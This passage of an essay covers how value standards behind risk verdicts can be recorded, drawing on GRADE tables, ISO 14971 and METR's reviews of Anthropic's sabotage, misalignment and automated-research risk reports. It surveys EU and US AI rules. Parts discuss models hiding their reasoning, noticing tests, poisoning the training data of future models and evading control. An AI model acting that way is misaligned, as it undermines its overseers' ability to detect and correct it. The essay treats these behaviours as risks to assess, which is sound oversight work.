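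The panel then fills in a table with one row for each criterion, such as the size of the benefits, the size of the harms, cost and fairness. In *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework* (Neumann, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2016), each row has four columns: the criterion, the panel's judgement, the research evidence and any additional considerations. Because the judgement and the evidence are in separate columns, a reader can accept one and reject the other.

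In the row on values, the panel judges how much the affected people care about each outcome, how certain the evidence about this is, and how much people differ. Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016), in the second part of *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, give the example of drugs that prevent strokes but can cause bleeding. A review had found that typical patients consider avoiding a stroke about three times as important as avoiding major bleeding in the stomach or gut. The evidence was of moderate certainty, and patients' views varied moderately.

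Suppose a panel uses that figure to judge a treatment that prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients but causes 20 major bleeds. At a ratio of three to one, preventing the strokes is worth as much as preventing 30 bleeds, so the treatment is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the ratio falls below two. A patient who considers a stroke only 1.5 times as bad as a bleed should therefore refuse it, although she and the panel agree on all the medical facts.

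When people differ this much, a panel can make a conditional recommendation instead of a strong one. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant failure (2026) explains that all or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation, while most would follow a conditional one but a substantial number would not. When a recommendation is conditional, doctors should therefore help each patient choose according to their own values.

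Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with an adapted version of a WHO recommendation on bedaquiline, a medicine for drug-resistant tuberculosis. In the available data, about 10 more patients per 100 died with the drug than without it, but the range was 0 to 89 more. The panel couldn't agree whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so it voted. Ten members thought they did, four thought they didn't, and two abstained, including the chair. The panel recommended the drug only for patients with few other options, reasoning that only they would be willing to take the risk. It committed to revising the recommendation by 2015, or sooner if substantial new data arrived.

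The detailed record lets a reader find a possible weakness in the panel's reasoning that the final recommendation alone would not reveal. The panel judged that the drug's effect on culture conversion, the point at which laboratories can no longer grow the bacteria from a patient's samples, was large enough to outweigh the harms for most patients. But in its entry on values, it treated culture conversion as less important to patients than death. The panel's judgement may still be justified, since clearing the bacteria is usually a step towards a cure.

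Panels sometimes find the table hard to fill in. Neumann and colleagues collected feedback on 15 guideline panels that met between 2012 and 2014. Six had major difficulty with the section on the balance of benefits and harms, and several had significant difficulty with the values row. Panel members confused *variability* (patients want different things) with *uncertainty* (nobody knows what patients want). Four of the ten methodologists who led the panels suggested separate questions for the two. But a GRADE template in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a later research protocol, still has one set of answers for both, such as "important uncertainty or variability".

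An AI developer should distinguish between not knowing what the public values and knowing that people disagree, because the two require different responses. If nobody knows how the public would weigh a small risk of a pandemic against faster medical research, the developer can commission surveys or citizens' panels. If the developer already knows that people disagree deeply, another survey won't help, and it has to explain whose view it followed.

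The ten methodologists in the study were mostly positive about the tables, but all of them belonged to the GRADE working group. The study is good evidence that real panels can fill in such a record in a meeting of a day or two, after a lot of preparation. It didn't test whether the tables led to better decisions.

A conditional recommendation also lets each patient choose, but a developer can't let each potential victim of a pandemic choose whether to accept the risk. For risks like this, a record of how much people's values differ can only show how many people's values the decision goes against.

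### Setting the criteria before the result

Makers of medical devices have to commit to risk criteria earlier. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, requires a manufacturer's top management to write a policy on how the company sets its criteria for acceptable risk. Staff then put the criteria for each device into a risk management plan, including criteria for harms whose probability they can't estimate. They compare each risk with the criteria, add safeguards where necessary, and judge the risk that remains in the device as a whole before it goes on sale. The standard doesn't set the acceptable level itself.

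The rule about harms with no reliable probability may be the most useful part for AI developers. A developer that can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe could decide in advance to judge such risks by severity alone, or to require two independent safeguards against each.

A manufacturer's risk file mainly serves the company, its certifiers and its regulators, and the public seldom sees it. AI developers could follow the same procedure but publish their criteria, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

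### Keeping disagreement in the record

Reports usually settle disagreement before anyone outside sees it. Majority votes remove it from labels, and a single signed verdict removes it from decisions.

Dataset builders can put disagreement over labels on record by keeping each person's ratings. Google researchers did this in DICES, a 2023 dataset in which more than 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset includes the raters' gender, age group and ethnicity, so others can check whether an average hides a split between groups. CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 set of questions for people who build labelled datasets, covers how they chose and paid the raters and how they dealt with disagreement.

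Labels can differ because some raters misread the question or click at random, so a developer should disclose which ratings it threw out and why. It also has to decide how many raters must object before it counts an answer as harmful. In the example with 100 answers, it could publish all three figures (10%, 18% and 30%) and state which one it compared with its limit.

In a revised version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) propose channels for dissent throughout AI development. They take the idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better overall, but the two aren't equal either, because they are good in very different ways. Which one people choose may still matter a great deal. More data won't show which is right, so Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to take part in the decision.

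They identify a dilemma at each of four stages, which the hiring software illustrates. When the employer decides what the software is for, it has to include enough people to make the decision legitimate but not so many that it never reaches one. When developers choose what information the software uses, leaving out career breaks may treat parents unfairly, while including them may reveal who has children. In testing, software that meets its written specification may still work badly in a real office. Once it is in use, applicants need either a realistic way to avoid it or a way to raise objections that someone will act on. Applying elsewhere does little to help them avoid it if most employers use the same product.

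Dobbe and colleagues add that if people still disagree after all this, not building the system should remain an option. Otherwise, opponents have little reason to take part, because the consultation can change only the details. Dobbe and colleagues' framework is conceptual, though, and they don't report a trial of it in a working company.

A report should describe objections as well as count them. The 10 to 4 vote on bedaquiline shows that the decision was close, but not why four people disagreed. STREAM's sample text is better because the company in it answers each of the three objections to its risk rating. Dissenters may need anonymity, especially staff who fear for their jobs.

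### What a value record should contain

Together, these methods suggest a short record for each major verdict. The entries below are for the invented hiring software.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Acceptable as a first screen |
| Standard used | Qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of passing |
| Source | A fairness measure from academic research; no law requires it |
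| Who chose it, and when | The head of recruitment, before the audit; no applicants took part |
| Whose interests count | The employer's and those of applicants it considers qualified |
| Judgements the standard relies on | Past managers' ratings determine who is qualified |
| Rivals considered | The four-fifths rule; interviewing every applicant |
| Would the verdict change? | Yes, under the four-fifths rule: the ratio is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.8 |
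| Dissent | Two of seven panel members think the managers undervalued group B; the employer will have outsiders re-rate 100 files |

Whether the verdict would change under a different standard deserves the most attention. If the software passed under every standard anyone had seriously proposed, the dispute would hardly matter and the employer could deal with it in a sentence. If the verdict does change, the record should give the point at which it changes. The lenient reviewer's decision to release the model would change at a ratio of 199 between the two possible losses.

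A company could make its standard look strict by comparing it only with weaker ones. The record should therefore include the strictest standard that a regulator or an affected group has seriously proposed, even if the company considers it unreasonable.

STREAM, the audit card and the main red-teaming templates don't require a record of contested value standards. STREAM comes closest, because developers have to disclose notable disagreements and the evidence that would have changed their conclusion, but they don't have to disclose which values would have changed it. Feffer and colleagues' questions for red-teamers include why one threat took priority over others, but this covers only the list of harms. A developer could fully comply with all of these documents without explaining what it means by "acceptable".

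### Box-ticking and lawsuits

Companies might fill in the fields with stock phrases. Orwat and colleagues expect something similar under the AI Act if standards bodies write rules mainly about procedures and documents, because companies may then focus on compliance and pay less attention to the people affected. Medicine has had this problem despite its long experience with GRADE. In a 2026 article about its guidelines, the *United European Gastroenterology Journal* announced that it would no longer accept nominal use of GRADE and would require strict adherence to the method's core principles.

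Some fields in a record are harder to fill with stock phrases than others. "We considered a range of ethical perspectives" could be written about any product, whereas an entry such as "The verdict changes under the four-fifths rule, because the ratio is 0.75" is specific to one product, and an outsider can check it. A short record with a few specific, checkable entries would be better than a long one, particularly as three of the methodologists in Neumann and colleagues' study already had concerns about the length of GRADE's tables.

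Legal exposure is a more serious obstacle. An employer that writes "we knew the ratio was 0.75 and went ahead" has created evidence that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use against it. Company lawyers will probably advise vague wording, or no record at all. Orwat and colleagues describe a related problem for organisations that deploy AI. The provider has to inform them of the residual risks, and if they use the system anyway, they may become defendants under discrimination or data protection law.

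Keeping no record doesn't remove this danger, however. Orwat and colleagues point out that a company that has certified its own system can still face action later if the authorities disagree with its judgement. A company should be in a better position if it can show that it compared several standards before seeing the results and answered its critics than if it can show nothing. This argument is weaker for discrimination, where a published number may come close to proving a violation, than for catastrophic risks, where few laws set a limit that a company could admit to breaking. Lawmakers could make companies less reluctant to keep records by treating an honest record as evidence of care, while leaving them liable for the harm.

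### Disputes that disclosure can't settle

Orwat and colleagues would go much further than disclosure. They argue that courts and legislatures normally decide when one person's fundamental rights may give way to another's, based on whether the restriction is necessary, proportionate and in the public interest. A company that makes the same decision weighs other people's rights against its own profits. Some rights, such as human dignity, shouldn't be open to such a trade. On this view, a company has no right to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, even if it documents the decision.

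This is convincing where a violation is grave and the people affected can't avoid the system, as with software that helps the police judge who is likely to offend. Someone who learns from a published record that the software disadvantages her group hasn't agreed to that disadvantage, and may have no alternative. A public limit would protect her in a way that the record doesn't.

But public authorities can't settle every value choice in advance. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that court rulings may take years, depend on somebody bringing a case and don't always apply to other situations. They also warn against imposing one definition of fairness everywhere, because even within medicine a hospital manager may need to compare groups while a doctor has to consider the individual patient. Somebody will have to choose a definition in each case and should record that choice.

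The record could also help authorities find the questions they need to answer. If forty employers publish records for similar software and use six different fairness standards, legislators can see that the law has left an important question open and what each answer would mean for applicants. The "source" field matters most here, because an entry such as "no law requires it" shows that the company chose the standard itself and that a public body could still overrule it.

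## How do outside reviewers check the step from evidence to verdict?

A developer can publish its evidence and its value standard and still reason badly from them to a verdict. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that examined the company's reasoning claim by claim. These are probably the best examples so far of how outsiders can check a verdict, although METR concentrated on the evidence and mostly did not examine the standard.

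Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would add 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, and the developer's limit is 0.1 points. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the estimate, for instance by looking at how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The reviewer can also check whether the estimate is within the limit, which is easy if 0.04 is exact but harder if the plausible range runs from 0.01 to 0.2. The reviewer can also ask whether the limit is right. It allows up to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and expertise in testing models doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether that is too many.

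A reviewer who writes "we agree with the developer" might mean only that 0.04 is a fair estimate. Readers therefore need to know which questions the reviewer tried to answer.

### How METR grades an argument

METR first identifies the claims that the developer's argument depends on. Developers don't always mark these claims, so METR partly relies on its own judgement to choose them. It then rates each claim on two criteria. *Adequacy of information* is whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill by sharing more. *Analytical rigour* is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is only as confident as the evidence allows.

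METR grades every problem it finds by how much it matters to the report's key conclusion. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A *significant* issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion. A *critical* issue is likely to affect the key conclusion itself. METR then states separately whether it agrees with each claim, and can use any evidence to decide, including its own tests. The separation matters because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a faulty method shouldn't be reused just because its conclusion was right.

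METR applied the method to Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in October 2025. Anthropic had examined nine ways in which sabotage by Claude Opus 4 might make a later catastrophe more likely, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It also claimed more generally that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that each of the nine ways added little risk. It fully agreed that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

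One minor issue was that Anthropic had cited the model's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick is barely any evidence about what a model can do. The mistake hardly mattered, because Anthropic had plenty of other evidence for the claim. A significant issue concerned hidden reasoning. METR thought Anthropic might be right about complex tasks but wrong about simple thoughts, such as a model noticing that it was in a test, and might therefore be overconfident. METR also asked Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently, much as STREAM requires for individual tests.

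Anthropic fixed many of the problems before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 and 3, some of them new. METR gives both counts in a footnote, which helps because readers who saw only the final documents would overestimate how sound Anthropic's first draft was. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions underlying METR's assessment, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but was unable to publish Anthropic's answers.

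In the pilot, METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. In its March review of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the verdict because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model's abilities, including preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations, which readers couldn't check.

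### A verdict that rested on 16 employees

The February 2026 Risk Report covered a different danger, that a model might automate scientific research and cause very fast progress in dangerous fields. Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way as "very low". It argued that the model couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and that AI research was probably among the first fields a model would automate, so the risk from automated research in any field was low for now. By then Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

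METR (2026) published its review of this argument in May. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as those who put it at 45%. Anthropic would have got a unanimous result even if all 16 had put the chance at 45%, which is not very low.

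Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

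Contacting only the people who gave alarming answers is a problem even if nobody pressured them. Some of the 11 who ticked the lowest box may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic didn't follow up with them. The follow-up could therefore only reduce the number of alarming answers. METR was more concerned that employees might feel pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation. It graded this as a minor issue because it had no reason to think the pressure was strong, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

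The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", the company's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR graded the small sample as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one. That seems right, because asking 1,000 people the same question would show more precisely how many thought the chance was below 50%, but not whether they thought it was 1% or 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each person had used the model. Even these changes might not be enough, because METR's own experiments with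 software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

### From "can't automate research" to "low risk"

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field but didn't argue for this. METR thought it was probably correct but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several sciences. Anthropic also treated full automation as the point where the danger begins. METR objected that progress could speed up enormously before then. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the research directions, research might be many times faster without being fully automated.

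METR rated five claims from this part of the report. The ratings below come from the updated version of the review.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, and isn't very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
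| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would be true if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its reports will need to cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR's "uncertain" is the closest it comes to judging the normative step. Anthropic claims that a finding about ability is *enough* to call a risk *low*, and both words depend on a standard. METR objected that evidence was missing, but it didn't say what it would count as low or how sure Anthropic should have been. If it had, readers could tell whether more evidence would turn the "uncertain" into a "yes" or whether some people would still disagree because they have a stricter standard.

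### Why METR agreed with the verdict anyway

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" verdict if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research on its own in key fields, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated any of those fields. Anthropic had also privately shared some useful evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but METR didn't think this would have been enough without the evidence from outside Anthropic.

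An example shows how strong the absence of reports can be. Suppose the survey leaves a reader thinking there is a 20% chance that the model can automate an important field. If it could, there would be a 95% chance of a credible public report within a few months. When no report appears, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1%:

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.012.

METR gave no figures like these, but its reasoning has the same form. That reasoning is sound for a model that millions of people can use. It wouldn't work for a model that only Anthropic's staff use, because the public would have no chance to notice what the model can do. It is also weaker for sabotage, since successful sabotage might leave no visible incident.

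Anthropic also did not have the evidence from those months of public use when it released the model. METR therefore confirmed that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but not that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it at the time. A company that keeps releasing models on weak evidence may be right about several and then wrong about a dangerous one.

METR's severity grades partly hide this problem. An issue counts as critical only if it is likely to affect the key conclusion, so good evidence from outside the report can lower a serious flaw's grade from critical to significant. METR acknowledged that it would probably have called some of the issues critical without the outside evidence. A reader who looks only at the table will see four agreements and no critical issues, and may conclude that Anthropic's report was sound. The table would be clearer with two columns for agreement, one based on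 the developer's evidence alone and the other on everything the reviewer knows.

### The original and updated reviews

On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original judged the report as it stood that day, and the updated version took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make on two issues. Anthropic would make clear that one employee had never directly answered the survey question, which METR had graded as a significant issue. It would also add "modest" to its description of the software improvements that staff had to imagine. Leaving that word out had slightly overstated the result, because the employees hadn't ruled out what the model might do with major improvements.

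METR's other criticisms remained, since rewording the report couldn't fix a survey that staff had already completed. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

METR recommends that people read the original version. Publishing it was important because METR found no issues in the updated version with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence, and someone who read only that version's summary might never learn that Anthropic had first counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had also published two versions of its March review, one for each draft of the sabotage report. Other reviewers could do the same with almost no extra work, and it would help readers see whether a developer tends to repeat a mistake.

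The official review began on 6 March and took more than seven weeks to reach these versions. METR said its conclusions didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

### The reviews of the August report

METR's October review covered the chapter in which Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating to "low". thezvi wrote in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had agreed with a rating of "very low" in March, so in October it was agreeing to a higher level of risk, which a simple count of agreements would miss.

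Anthropic divided the chapter into eight numbered claims, many of which include a likelihood. For example, it considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe harmful tendencies across most situations without anyone knowing, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have them. Suppose these phrases meant 2% and 60%. The chance that a model has such tendencies *and* the safeguards fail would be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If "very unlikely" meant 5%, the result would be 2%. A reviewer can check both inputs and how Anthropic combines them, but still needs a standard to decide whether 0.8% or 2% is "low".

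The chapter also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model might well find mistakes that people missed, but readers shouldn't count a review by the company's own model as an outside opinion.

METR had much more access for its November review, which again covered automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Both findings can be true because the threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, so it can be crossed while the risks are still low.

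Anthropic had taken a different view in August, when it estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR compared the public report with the private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating. An outsider with only the public text could hardly have found this, because it required comparing that text with what Anthropic knew.

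The evidence came from METR's 11-week investigation. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, it could use benchmark scores for internal models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews had a fixed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

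The main remaining evidence is the benchmark trend, from which METR derived its estimate of 1.9. From all the evidence together, METR put the rate at about twice its earlier level, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. With a range that wide, METR could claim little more than "plausible". METR was also judging the rate in October, whereas the review concerned the models of July.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". She may have meant that it was crossed by November, in which case she and the reviewers don't contradict each other. METR also disclosed that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it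 received more detailed information. That part of the findings calls for caution, since more data might have changed METR's view again. But Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just trying to confirm what it already believed.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were right because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where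 it stood against its policy. He didn't respond in the statement to METR's finding that the public report had understated the acceleration.

The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold an explanation of which methods worked best, but a weaker reason to withhold overall figures, which would show competitors that Anthropic was speeding up but not how. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic of an "intelligence explosion" thought METR's report was "missing too much", and that Cotra, who is far more worried, also wanted much more concrete evidence. The redactions therefore left both without enough evidence to settle their disagreement.

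Mother Jones also reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did publish an unwelcome finding about the August report shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. The headline result is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because investors may welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast.

### What Anthropic asks reviewers to judge

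In Section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers whether the risk report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and how the company could reduce the risks further. These topics closely match the headings METR had used in the pilot.

Reviewers also have to describe the general nature and scope of the redactions, say whether they accept Anthropic's stated reasons, and judge whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's. They must also say whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report. In the pilot, METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. In its May review, METR didn't assess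 whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind its argument.

Under the policy, reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies, including how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says it shouldn't choose teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. The people who carry out the review, and their superiors, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve it.

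Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before outside reviewers comment on it, so the review can influence only what the company does next. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, which would be a clear improvement.

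Anthropic published its report on 14 August, and METR's reviews came out 67 and 83 days later. The full review process has a 30-day target, but that process wasn't compulsory in this case, so the delay broke no rule. However, the Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two newer internal models between August and October, so when METR published its verdict on the models from July, readers had no comparable verdict on the newer ones.

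The rule that makes external review compulsory is circular, because it applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold. In August Anthropic concluded that its models hadn't, so the rule didn't apply. METR happened to be investigating anyway and thought the models plausibly had crossed it. If Anthropic hadn't invited METR in, the rule would have failed just when an outside check was most useful. The trust's power to request a review at any time offers some protection, but a better rule would require a review whenever a model has plausibly crossed the threshold.

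Anthropic also plans to commission a separate third-party review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions, so a reviewer could find that the company had published every report on time, with all the right signatures, even if one of its verdicts was badly wrong.

### Which questions the reviews answered

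The table compares METR's main conclusions with the three questions from the start of this section.

| Review | Does the evidence support the estimate? | Does the model stay below the threshold? | Is the threshold right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Yes, with some overconfidence | Not a main finding | Not a main finding |
| March 2026, sabotage | Partly; METR agrees with the estimate, helped by experience of public use | Not a main finding | Not a main finding |
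| May 2026, automated research | No, but METR agrees with the estimate | Yes, if the threshold is full automation | Partly: the danger could begin before full automation |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | METR questions the method but affirms low risk | Not a main finding | Not a main finding |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | METR agrees that the risk was low | Plausibly not | Not a main finding |

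METR checked the evidence in every review, but it compared models with a threshold mainly in the two reviews on automated research, where Anthropic's threshold was definite enough to allow it. The misalignment threshold in Anthropic's policy is much vaguer. It applies once it is "plausible" that a widely used AI system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A reviewer can say whether that seems plausible, but can't work out how far a model is from the threshold.

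The May review contains the only substantial criticism of a threshold, METR's objection that full automation is a poor marker for where the danger begins. This objection is empirical, so experts could in principle settle it with evidence about how fast research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. METR didn't address the value judgement behind any threshold, which is how much danger a company may impose on other people.

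None of the main conclusions in the five reviews is about whether the benefits justified the risk. Anthropic's instructions to reviewers don't mention that judgement. Reviewers could dispute it as one of the report's key claims, but METR was asked to review only the section on automated research in the February report, and none of the five claims it rated there concerns benefits. People who cite METR's agreement that the risk was "very low" as support for releasing the model are therefore claiming more than METR did.

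METR has good reason not to judge whether the benefits justify the risk. Its staff are experts in measuring what models can do, and nobody chose them to decide how much risk the public should bear. If METR made that judgement, it would only move from one private organisation to another. However, the cost-benefit argument also contains factual claims that a reviewer could check. Anthropic counts its influence on the rest of the industry as a benefit, so a reviewer could look for safety practices that other companies adopted because of it. A reviewer could also check for consistency. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", so a reviewer could ask whether the benefits it had already counted were large enough to cover the increase or whether it had to find more.

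Other organisations have published little so far. As of mid-November, SecureBio doesn't seem to have published its review of the August report's weapons chapter. METR's review of the February report left out the equivalent sections because METR lacked the expertise. Anthropic's verdicts on weapons, where a mistake could kill the most people soonest, have therefore received less published outside scrutiny than its verdicts on automated research.

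People without special access have done some of this checking. In a commentary on the August report, thezvi complained that Anthropic had conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also found it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its main threat models because it didn't consider them catastrophic enough. That objection concerns which harms count, so he could raise it without confidential data.

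## What do laws and official codes require, and who sets the standard?

Governments, unlike METR's reviewers, have the authority to decide how much danger Anthropic may impose on the public. But under the laws and codes governments had adopted by December 2026, developers mostly choose their own acceptable level of risk and then have to describe or justify it.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What goes into the reports, and who gets them | Outside assessor | Acceptable level of risk |
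|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Applies to companies that sign it | Model report with a justification for accepting the risk, to the EU's AI Office | Required, with exceptions | The developer sets criteria and defends them |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework and transparency reports, to the public; internal-use risks and serious incidents, to the state | Optional; the developer discloses how far it used any | Left to the developer |
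| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; the state is still writing the rules | Audit report, to the company that ordered it | Optional; the laws regulate who may do the work | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Framework, transparency reports and audit results | Required every year | No fixed level; the developer writes the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Optional | Left to the developer |
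| White House accord | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | Assessors' findings, to a committee of the company's board | Promised, but undefined | None |

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts wrote with a lot of input from AI companies, sets out one way to comply. The code binds only its signatories, and other providers must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

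When a developer judges a model's risks acceptable, the code requires more of it than any of the American laws do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) quotes the code's rule that a model report must contain a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The developer must also state the conditions under which it would no longer hold, much like the expiry condition on an audit card. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

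However, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. For each danger, it normally defines tiers of model capability, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. One signatory could refuse to release a model that helps novices make a weapon, while another could refuse only if the model helps trained biologists, and both could justify their choice in detail. The AI Office can question a weak justification, but the code sets no limit that the office could compare the risk with.

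Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test for weapons risks and the developer initially decides who is qualified.

### What California's first year has shown

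The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards and uses third parties. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results, and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, and a company may lawfully report that it involved no outside evaluators.

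The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It does not set an acceptable probability for such an incident. In the earlier example of ten groups trying to build a pathogen, one developer might accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and another 1 in 100. Both could comply, provided each described its approach and followed it. Delaney and colleagues similarly point out that California and New York require companies to follow their plans but set no minimum standard for those plans.

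Developers therefore have a reason to be vague. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a violation can cost up to $1 million. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to delay release if a tester defeats its filters in under 40 hours than to show that it broke a promise of "appropriate testing". The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, so the incentive may not be strong, but it still discourages developers from setting the definite thresholds that outsiders need.

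Two other provisions help readers more. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as secrecy and security allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

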